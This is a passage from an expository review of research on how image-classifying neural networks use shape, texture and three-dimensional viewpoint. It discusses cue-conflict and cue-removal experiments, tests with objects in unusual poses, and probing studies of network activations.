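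Architecture made a modest difference too. Among 16 accurate networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the primate visual system, had a shape bias of only 20.3 per cent. Replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the matching convolutional version.

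A network with a low shape bias can still encode much of the information about shape, even though that information has little influence on its answer. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The probes identified the shape class of 66.2 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture class of 80.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent by chance. Accuracy for shape fell after the network averaged its feature maps over all positions.

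### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Later researchers have questioned whether the scores measure a preference for texture at all. One problem is that style transfer copies parts of an object's shape along with its texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, give the example of a boat with the "texture" of chairs, where parts of the chairs' outlines are still visible. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised those parts. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Geirhos and colleagues deliberately counted a repeated object as a texture. Under the definitions used here, a repeated object would count as local shape.

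Kim and colleagues found that the classes networks recognised well by shape in cue-conflict images tended to be those they recognised well from edge drawings, rather than from silhouettes. This suggests that the shape cue in these images is not the object's overall form.

Texture also covers more of the image than the object does, because style transfer fills the background too, so the elephant skin extends beyond the cat. ResNet-50 averages its class scores over 49 positions, and evidence for the texture class can come from all of them, while the cat occupies only some. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture regardless of which cue the network relies on more in ordinary photographs.

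Their third objection concerns the human results. The answer icons were small silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to match shapes, and the textures were hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in each cue-conflict image, they got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent. If the two kinds of recognition are independent, someone who chooses at random whenever they recognise both would give the shape answer for 62 per cent of the images and the texture answer for 26 per cent. That is a shape bias of about 71 per cent without any preference for shape. Difficulty with the textures could therefore explain a good part of the human score of 95.9 per cent, though probably not all of it.

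Shape bias does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that is right about the shape in 8 per cent of images and about the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2), or 80 per cent. A network that is right in 80 and 20 per cent gets the same score. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, even if it has not improved at recognising shape.

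They also object to limiting the answers to 16 classes. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't on the list, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". The limit made little difference for ResNet-50, whose shape bias was 22 per cent with the restricted list and 19 per cent with all thousand classes.

### A test with one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues designed a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by form, such as hourglass and clock, and ten recognised mainly by surface, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 photographs per class. They made each shape picture by separating the object from its background, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They made each texture picture by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and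 rearranging them. People named 99 per cent of the shape pictures and 87 per cent of the texture pictures correctly, so the two tasks were closer in difficulty than those in the old test.

The score takes account of the correct class's rank among all thousand. For N pictures in which the correct class has rank r_i, the sensitivity to a cue is

(1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i.

First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Because shape and texture are scored separately, a network can do well or badly on both. The table compares these scores with the older shape bias, calculated over all thousand classes. ViT, Swin and CMT are transformers, although CMT also contains convolutions.

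| Network | Shape bias, cue conflict | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 2% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 19% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Inception V3 | 56% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 34% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 24% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 33% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

ResNet-50 looks strongly biased towards texture on the old test and evenly balanced on the new one. Swin-B is more sensitive to shape than ViT-B, but its shape bias is lower because it is also more sensitive to texture. Among the convolutional networks, sensitivity to shape rose with the width of the receptive field (rank correlation 0.94). The transformers had more varied training than the convolutional networks in the table, so their higher scores may not come from their architecture.

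The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered slightly to mislead it. The network trained on the largest alterations of one type reached a shape bias of 74 per cent with the restricted list of answers, but its sensitivity to shape on the new test was 0.43, lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's. Several ResNet-50s trained on mixtures of photographs had a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary one, but their sensitivity to shape exceeded 0.8.

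Kim and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, a family of vision-language models that learn to match pictures with captions. On the old test, only one of three versions differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture, but on the new test all three were biased toward shape.

The new test better shows how much a network can use each cue, but it has a weakness as a measure of preference, because no picture contains both cues for the network to choose between. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, for example that training aimed at shape increased the preference for shape. This check would not reveal whether the expectations were wrong. They also found that the expected effects were no longer statistically significant when they used classes with less distinctive shapes or textures.

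### Taking away one cue

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict or isolating them, and measured what share of its original accuracy a network kept. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday classes, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence.

To disrupt global shape, the experimenters cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape as well, they used a 6 × 6 grid. A bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but mostly preserves strong edges, reduced texture. Converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by the same kind of noise as in the cue-conflict experiment. They then chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons, and could also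 answer "not clear". No one saw the same photograph twice. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above one half.

The table shows what share of their accuracy people and networks kept. All classified at least 85 per cent of the original photographs correctly.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
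| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and 83 per cent when the image was shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid, but only 28 per cent when it was shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. A tile in the 3 × 3 grid is about 75 pixels wide, enough to hold a dog's head or a car's wheel in many photographs. A tile in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so such parts are often split between tiles. The small loss from the 3 × 3 shuffle agrees with the earlier finding that networks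 can recognise an object without its overall arrangement.

Training made a large difference even within one architecture. A ResNet-50 trained for longer and with more varied pictures kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle. CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from 400 million pictures with captions, came closest to people in every condition except greyscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. EfficientNet had also been trained extensively, but it kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle.

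Burgert and colleagues repeated the comparison on all thousand classes. The standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy after texture smoothing and 24 per cent after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the smoothing did in 88 per cent of classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes with distinctive surfaces, including zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall. Smoothing texture reduced accuracy much more in ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images than in those trained on everyday photographs, and many networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

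The experiment weakens the claim that ResNet-50 depends mainly on texture, but it did not suppress the two cues equally. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A network that relied equally on both would probably do worse after the shuffle. Photographs that ResNet-50 classified very confidently may also contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object, which would explain why smoothing did more harm on the full set of classes.

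Shuffling also creates straight edges that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the narrow strips along the tile boundaries of a shuffled picture and pasted them over the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54 per cent on these pictures and 7 per cent on fully shuffled ones, so the strips alone accounted for about half of the loss. With a 4 × 4 grid, they accounted for about two fifths. The researchers note that the strips also interrupt real contours, so part of this effect may be damage to shape. They did not run this control for the 6 × 6 grid, but if the proportion was similar, the strips could account for 30 to 35 of the 72 percentage points that ResNet-50 lost.

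ConvNeXt-V2 was much less sensitive to false edges, scoring 91 per cent with the pasted 8 × 8 grid. The better-trained ResNet-50 scored 55 per cent, almost the same as the standard one. The better-trained model's advantage after the 6 × 6 shuffle is therefore unlikely to come only from tolerating false edges better, even though some of its training pictures contained pasted rectangles.

### Why BagNets succeed on patches of similar size

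These results seem to conflict with those for BagNets. BagNet-33 labels most ordinary photographs correctly from patches only 33 pixels wide. The tiles in the 6 × 6 shuffle are slightly larger, at 224/6 or about 37 pixels, but ResNet-50 loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the shuffled images.

Most of the patches that a BagNet uses would not survive the shuffle. Its patches overlap, so they start at many different positions, and only those that fall entirely inside one tile keep their contents. For tiles t pixels wide and patches w pixels wide, the share of possible positions that meet this condition is about

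((t − w + 1)/t)².

With t = 37 and w = 33, the share of patches that stay intact is (5/37)², or 1.8 per cent. Nearly every patch would contain a false edge between unrelated tiles, so even a network that used only 33-pixel patches could do badly on these pictures. With the 3 × 3 shuffle, about a third of the patches would stay intact, which might be enough to label many pictures correctly.

VGG-16's success on pictures scrambled by texture synthesis fits this account, because texture synthesis scatters the parts of an object without cutting them along a grid. The result suggests that moving the parts harms recognition less than cutting through them, although VGG-16 is a different network from ResNet-50.

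ResNet-50 also differs from a BagNet, which training forces to find whatever evidence a small patch contains. ResNet-50 can learn to combine neighbouring patches and may then fail when they no longer fit together. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it was more than twice as sensitive to outlines as BagNet-33. The BagNet results show that small patches are sufficient for most labels, and the shuffles suggest that the standard ResNet-50 normally uses somewhat larger pieces. Running BagNet-33 on the same shuffled photographs would help separate this use of larger pieces from the effect of the cuts.

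The papers on the two sides of the texture dispute therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Chair legs and bottle necks count as part of the texture in the cue-conflict test and as local shape in the removal experiment. On either account, the standard ResNet-50 gets most of its evidence from regions much smaller than the object.

### Shape bias and robustness

If shape is a more dependable cue than texture, networks with a higher shape bias should cope better with distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues reported that the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs was more accurate than the standard one under nearly every distortion they tried, except blur. They also reported that joint training on ordinary and repainted photographs reduced a standard measure of error over 15 kinds of corruption from 76.7 to 69.3, although neither network had trained on those corruptions.

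But repainting also exposes a network to much more varied pictures, which could improve robustness by itself. Burgert and colleagues cite two later studies on this question. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues found that stylised training may improve robustness independently of shape bias, and Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. Accuracy may also improve independently of shape bias. After joint training, the network that Geirhos and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary photographs was less accurate than the standard network. It became more accurate only with fine-tuning, when it lost nearly all of its extra shape bias.

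Whether ordinary accuracy rises or falls with shape bias depends on what the experimenter varies. In the table of training changes above, accuracy fell as shape bias rose, but Hermann and colleagues found that the two rose together across architectures. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal with more recent networks. On their own test, however, accuracy rose with preference for shape in both comparisons, but when only the training differed, it also rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture.

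Whether shape helps also depends on the pictures. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with one whose filters covered a wider area, which encourages the use of shape. They froze both networks and trained only a new last layer on several small datasets. The shape-biased network was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches and 2.1 points better on silhouettes, but 26.5 points worse at distinguishing dog breeds. The coat may be better evidence than shape when breeds have similar bodies.

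### Flat outlines and solid objects

Even a network with a shape bias of 100 per cent might not represent the three-dimensional form of objects. The cat with elephant skin has the contours of one cat photographed from one direction, and a network could label it by matching those contours to similar ones from its training. Training on stylised images does not change this, because repainting a photograph of a car replaces the car's surface but keeps the viewpoint.

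The contours inside an object, such as the line where a car's bonnet meets its windscreen, carry some information about depth. To check whether their drawings preserve this information, Kim and colleagues used another network to estimate a depth map for each original photograph, showing how far each visible point was from the camera. Networks tended to do well on the same classes whether they saw the drawings or the depth maps. But a depth map also contains the object's flat outline, which would be enough to produce this correlation. The researchers acknowledge that their shape pictures may not fully capture three-dimensional geometry or the effects of viewpoint.

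Removal experiments have the same problem. Shuffling the tiles of a photograph destroys both the flat arrangement of a car's parts and the appearance of a solid object, so either loss could explain a drop in accuracy. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the outline while keeping the solid object the same, for example by rotating the car.

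## Tests with objects seen from unfamiliar viewpoints

A classifier that represents a car's three-dimensional shape should still recognise the car when it is turned, while one that stores typical views should fail on views unlike those it has stored. The two accounts therefore predict different results for an overturned car, provided the training photographs include few overturned cars.

ImageNet probably meets that condition for many classes. Its photographs come largely from Flickr, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that such sites collect pictures people want to share. A typical chair in ImageNet stands upright in a room where chairs belong, seen from one of a few directions. The validation photographs have the same bias.

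### Rendered vehicles in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to show objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. They bought about 100 digital models of objects and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and the rest were street objects such as traffic lights. The background was a plain colour, so the network could not use a street scene to identify the object. To check that rendering did not cause errors, they first tested the convolutional network Inception-v3 on 36 ordinary views of each object. It labelled 83 per cent correctly, compared with 77 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

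When the objects were placed in random poses, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09 per cent of the pictures correctly for the median object. Its answers, most of them wrong, included 990 of the 1000 ImageNet classes.

The poses in this experiment were random in position and distance as well as rotation. Correct answers came mostly at short distances, so in many of the failures the object may have been very small in the picture. The 3 per cent figure therefore overstates the effect of rotation. But the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. Distance affects the image of a ball too, so this difference suggests that rotation caused a large share of the errors.

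In a second experiment, the researchers started from poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one quantity at a time. Random rotations about a single axis caused errors in 69 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the axis, compared with 42 per cent for sideways shifts. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error, even though it hardly changes which surfaces are visible. Errors after small rotations may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to small changes in the image, so errors after large rotations are better evidence about whether the network has learned three-dimensional structure.

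ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that this may be because the photographs used to train both networks lack these poses, or because both networks are fragile even on poses close to those they know.

### Household objects in ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues avoided the slightly artificial look of rendered pictures by asking 5,982 workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker's phone named an object and showed a box with faces labelled as the object's sides, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from a normal position to a random one, and the worker turned the object to match. The phone also specified one of four rooms and one of three camera angles. After checking the pictures, the researchers kept 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap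 with ImageNet.

The ObjectNet study tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet pictures than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap did not close. ResNet-152 labelled 29 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, while seven people asked to name the objects were right about 95 per cent of the time.

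To explain the loss, the researchers compared ResNet-152's performance on the best and worst backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. They ranked the conditions within each factor separately for each class, then averaged over classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle.

These gaps are hard to interpret, because ranking conditions by their results produces a gap even when the conditions make no difference. ObjectNet has about 160 photographs per class, or 40 for each background. At an accuracy of 29 per cent, the standard error for 40 photographs is

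√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The best and worst of four such measurements differ by about two standard errors on average, which is already close to 15 points. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three camera angles. Both figures would be somewhat lower if we allowed for differences between classes, but chance could still account for much of the reported gaps.

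The gaps therefore don't show how much of the total drop in accuracy on ObjectNet comes from viewpoint. Indoor lighting, phone cameras, unusual examples of a class and the way workers framed the objects may all have contributed. ObjectNet does show that networks from 2012 to 2018 depended heavily on conditions typical of ImageNet photographs. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class, its accuracy rose only from 29 to 50 per cent. Evidently the features below that layer did not make the objects easy to tell apart in the new conditions.

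### Unseen combinations of car and direction

Neither study controlled which views the networks had originally learned from. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) controlled this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* by building their own training sets. One set consisted of rendered street scenes with five models of car. The cars faced directions between front and side, which the researchers divided into five ranges of 18 degrees. This gave a grid of 25 combinations of model and direction.

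The experiment held out five combinations of car model and viewing direction, with each model and each direction held out once, so all of them still appeared in training. A network might train on images of a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to recognise the Thunderbird from the side. The networks started from random weights and learned to name both the model and the direction.

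The researchers varied how many of the remaining combinations they used for training but kept the number of pictures at about 3,400, so using more combinations meant fewer pictures of each. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the training views became more diverse, while accuracy on new pictures of the trained combinations fell somewhat. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

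A more diverse training set is more likely to include a view close to the held-out one, but that cannot fully explain why accuracy on the held-out combinations improves. Madan and colleagues tested this explanation by starting with the closest directions and adding increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose.

Two separate networks, one to identify the car's model and one to identify its direction, did much better on held-out combinations of model and direction than a single network that shared its convolutional layers between the two tasks. The shared network still did worse when its width was doubled. On the combinations used in training, it did as well as the separate networks or slightly better.

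The researchers looked for an explanation in the units of the last convolutional layer. For each unit, they calculated the average activation for every combination of model and direction, and rescaled these averages to run from 0 to 1. Consider a unit that responds most strongly to the Thunderbird. Let a be its average over all directions for the Thunderbird, and b its average for the other cars. Its *selectivity* is

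S = (a − b)/(a + b),

and its *invariance* is

I = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the Thunderbird across directions).

The unit's *specialisation* is the geometric mean √(S · I). Suppose its activations for the Thunderbird are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 across the five directions, which average 0.9, and its average for the other cars is 0.1. Then S = (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 and I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.8, so its specialisation is 0.8. If the unit responded fully to the Thunderbird's front view and not at all to its other views, its invariance would be 0. The corresponding scores for direction identify units that respond to one direction whatever the car.

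Specialisation and accuracy on the held-out combinations both rose with the diversity of the training views, and both were higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the units to see whether accuracy changed. Even a perfectly specialised unit only groups the trained views of a car together, without relating them in space.

Recognising a new combination of car model and viewpoint is also easier than recognising a car from a direction in which no car appeared during training. For a new combination, the training images include the sides of other cars, so the network can learn which details vary between models and which only indicate the direction. It can then identify the Thunderbird from a detail visible in both its trained and its held-out views, such as the shape of a headlamp.

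In a harder test, Madan and colleagues trained networks on views of cars from front to side, then had them name the same cars from side to back. Diversity and separate networks helped here too. But these views still show the side of the car, so a network could use some of the details it had already learned. A view from directly behind would show parts that the front views did not, such as the tail lights. Even a network that had built an accurate solid model from front views could not predict their shape. The fairest test would show familiar surfaces from a new angle, for example the bonnet and roof from high above.

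### Larger networks and larger collections

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and versions of CLIP. They rendered 17 objects at a fixed distance and turned each about one axis at a time. A ResNet-50 labelled all the objects with more than 90 per cent accuracy when they were within 10 degrees of upright. On average, the 38 networks were 29.5 percentage points less accurate at the other angles.

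The drop in accuracy ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Architecture and training goal made little difference, but networks trained on very large collections usually did better. The smallest drop was for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network with 480 million parameters, trained on 300 million photographs in addition to ImageNet. A version with 66 million parameters, trained by the same method on the same collection, did no better than many networks trained on much less data. More photographs evidently helped most when the network was also large. We would expect the opposite if a shortage of parameters forced networks to learn three-dimensional forms.

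These losses are much smaller than the near-total failure in the earlier study, partly because the objects were not moved farther away. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When they also made the objects smaller, the total loss ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points.

The researchers also rotated objects within the plane of the picture, like the hand of a clock, and most networks lost nearly as much accuracy as when the objects turned in depth. Rotation within the plane brings no new surface into view, so a network could cope with it by rotating the flat image, without representing the object's solid form. Much of the loss in tests of unusual poses may therefore come from unfamiliarity with tilted objects.

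The best networks provide clearer evidence that rotation in depth is a problem. The Noisy Student networks were trained on rotated pictures and were very robust when the whole picture was rotated, but less so when the object was rotated in depth. Their accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees. At such angles, the largest of them labelled a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp. Some errors were easier to understand, since a jeep seen from underneath is hard to tell from other cars.

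Ordinary changes of viewpoint reduced accuracy less. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people made while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large collections lost almost no accuracy. The videos show objects from many sides but usually in their normal position, so a network that performs well on them may still fail on an overturned object.

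### People and networks on the same pictures

Of these studies, only the ObjectNet study gave a score for people, from a preliminary test with seven participants. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on 147 rendered pictures of 51 objects. Each question offered two possible names for the object. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering coloured noise to interrupt further processing. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit.

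The researchers tested five vision networks, two of them convolutional (SWAG and ConvNeXt), and seven vision-language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
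| SWAG, best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the five vision networks lost about a third of their accuracy when objects were rotated. When people saw the objects for only 40 milliseconds, they still did well on upright ones but did about as badly as the networks on rotated ones.

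The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected them using a Noisy Student EfficientNet, which had mislabelled 45 of the 96 rotated pictures. For those 45, the wrong name offered was the one EfficientNet had given. The five networks averaged 54.2 per cent on them, barely better than guessing. On the other 51 they averaged 80.0 per cent, while people with no time limit were right almost every time. The selection therefore exaggerates the gap between people and networks but does not account for all of it.

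Although the networks and the people who saw pictures for 40 milliseconds had similar scores, they often made different mistakes. To measure this, the researchers compared how often two observers were both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Two observers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the pictures. Beyond chance, the networks agreed with one another much more than they did with people. All five networks mislabelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, whereas most people got it right. People had more difficulty with a jellyfish, whose overall shape resembles a lampshade, while the networks may have identified it from the pattern on its surface. The researchers conclude that even at 40 milliseconds, people rely more on overall structure than the networks do. This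 is plausible, but they inferred it from examples and did not vary structure and surface independently.

The two Gemini models nearly matched people who had no time limit. They may have learned from more pictures of rotated objects, or they may have used the two names to reinterpret the image. The digital objects were also available online, so pictures of them could have been in the training data. Google has published too little about the models to decide between these explanations. At least some systems available in 2024 could pass this test, but that is not evidence about standard convolutional classifiers. The other models' scores may not apply to their successors.

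### Slow recognition and stored views

People have trouble with unfamiliar views too. Pierre Jolicoeur found in 1985 that people take longer to name a drawing of an everyday object the further it is turned from upright. Such delays are one reason to think that people also depend partly on familiar views. A network's errors on an overturned car therefore don't prove that it recognises objects in a fundamentally different way from people.

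But people in the newer experiment overcame the difficulty when they had no time limit, taking two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may gather more evidence over time, or that signals may pass back and forth between areas of the brain. A standard convolutional network passes each picture through its layers once and does the same amount of computation for an upright car as for an overturned one. However, people in the untimed trials could also see both names alongside the picture and check each against it, while in the timed trials the names appeared only afterwards, so the comparison is not purely one of time. People could also have used the extra time to compare the picture with more stored views, so their success does not show that they rotate a solid model in their minds.

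Another reply is that a large enough set of stored views would work as well as a three-dimensional model. The number required depends on how far an object can turn from a stored view and still be recognisable. If each view covers rotations of up to θ radians in any direction, its share of all possible orientations is

(θ − sin θ)/π.

For 10 degrees, this is about one part in 3,500, so the network would need at least 3,500 views of the object. For 20 degrees it would need at least 450, and for 30 degrees at least 130. ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 photographs per class, more than the minimum for 20 degrees, but they show many different objects and cluster around a few usual views. A collection of 300 million photographs contains many more unusual views, which could explain why networks trained on it do better, whether or not they represent solid forms.

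Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet together with strange poses of their 30 objects. When they tested it on random new poses of the same objects, its error rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with 99.67 per cent for the original AlexNet. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate was still 89.2 per cent. We would expect this result if the network had learned many views of particular objects rather than a general way of relating one view of a bus to another. But training on so few objects would do little to encourage more general learning. The experiments with held-out combinations suggest that training on several similar cars, each from several directions, can produce more transfer.

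Enough stored views of a familiar object would give the same labels from every side as a three-dimensional model. The two would give different results for a new object that the network had seen from only one direction, because the network would have no stored views of its other sides.

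## Probing studies: reading depth and pose from a network's activations

A network that mislabels an overturned car may still encode in its activations how far away each part of the car is and which way the car faces, even if the last layer uses neither. Researchers look for such information by training probes on the activations of the frozen network. They have read depth, pose and outlines from networks trained only to label pictures. Whether these readings are evidence of a three-dimensional concept depends on how much of the computation happens in the probe and on whether the network's label depends on the information.

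### How a probing study works

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether ResNet-50's activations indicate the direction a car faces, from front-on (0 degrees) to side-on (90 degrees). She passes pictures of cars with known directions through the frozen network and records the activations h of one layer, for example the 2048 averages just below the class scores. A linear probe then estimates the direction as

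y = v · h + c,

where v is a list of 2048 weights and c is a constant. She chooses v and c to make the errors on these pictures as small as possible, then measures the errors on new pictures.

The probe must be tested on new pictures, because a linear probe with 2048 weights can fit almost any values, even random ones, assigned to 2048 pictures. The new pictures should also show different cars from the ones used to fit the probe. Otherwise the probe could learn how each car looks from each direction.

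Even when a probe scores well on new cars, the experimenter repeats the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. This comparison is needed because a car looks wider from the side than from the front, so almost any description of the image that preserves width would give a rough estimate of direction. If the probe accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in direction with the trained network and 60 per cent with the untrained one, training has added only 10 points. The architecture alone determines the spatial scales that each layer can represent, so *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* recommends comparing architectures in their untrained state. *Prune and distill* (2022) compares trained and random versions of VGG-16, measuring how much information the units in each layer carry about an image's category. In the trained version, this information rose sharply only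 in the late layers.

### When the probe does the work

A probe with several layers can learn facts that are missing from the network's activations. If the activations indicate only that a picture contains a car, where the car is and how large it looks, a strong probe trained on thousands of depth maps could still learn the usual form of a car and draw a standard one in the right place. It would correctly put the bonnet nearer than the windscreen, but the car's form would be stored in the probe and not in the network. A probe trained on the early layers could even compute depth from scratch. Training the same probe directly on the pixels would show how much it can do without the network.

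A linear probe is less likely than a stronger one to add knowledge of its own, but it can miss information encoded in a more complicated form. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, see no reason why a network should encode depth linearly, and they used a stronger probe. Like a linear probe, a unit in the next layer begins by adding up weighted activations, so it could use anything a linear probe can read from the activations the unit receives. If only a stronger probe succeeds, the network might need several more layers to extract the same information.

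### Early work on pose and shape

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?*, used probes to test whether a network responds the same way to different views of an object. For each object class, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of AlexNet's last hidden layer. If the layer responds alike to the front and the side of a horse, a classifier trained only on side views should also find horses seen from the front. For 12 classes whose front and side views differ clearly, leaving out either view from training lowered the average detection score by less than 2 per cent.

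The researchers called this invariance to pose, which is the opposite of encoding pose. AlexNet's training photographs showed horses from many sides, all with the same label, so a layer could pass the test merely by grouping those views together.

In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues trained the classifiers on computer-rendered objects and tested them on real photographs. Training on plain grey objects against a white background gave a score of 30.1 per cent, slightly better than the 28.9 per cent for objects with realistic colours and backgrounds. Since the grey objects had no surface pattern, the classifiers must have found usable information about shape in AlexNet's activations. This is compatible with AlexNet's bias towards texture in later tests, because a network can encode shape and still give it little weight. When the researchers halved the number of digital models per class,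 the score fell to 23.5 per cent. The activations evidently still varied with differences in shape between individual chairs.

Later work found that classifiers can retain information about pose, despite AlexNet's tolerance of different views. Ha Hong and colleagues reported in 2016 that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys carry information about an object's position, size and pose. According to Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann's *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021), the same study found such information in a network trained only to categorise objects. The test pictures showed three-dimensional objects in random positions, sizes and poses, on unrelated backgrounds. The network's top hidden layer gave the best readings for every property. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal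 visual cortex* (2016) describes the neurons and networks as carrying comparable information.

A classifier can carry pose information near its top layers just by storing separate views of an object, so finding that information there isn't evidence of a three-dimensional model. Suppose one unit responds to a car's front view, another to a view at 45 degrees and a third to its side view. A linear probe can weight them 0, 45 and 90. If the first two units are each at 0.5 and the third is at 0, the probe returns 22.5 degrees, although nothing in the network represents how the side of the car joins the front.

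*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compares convolutional networks trained on rendered pictures to estimate position and pose with networks trained to name the category. The two kinds of network had very similar internal activations, especially in the early and middle layers. Much of the early processing may therefore serve both tasks. This helps explain why pose can be read from a classifier's activations, and why finding it there reveals little about how the classifier chooses a label.

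### Depth and surface normals

El Banani and colleagues tested whether 26 trained models, most of them vision transformers, encode the form of the visible surface and whether they give the same physical point similar features in different views. They did not fine-tune the models, because good results after fine-tuning might mean only that the weights were a convenient starting point for learning about depth.

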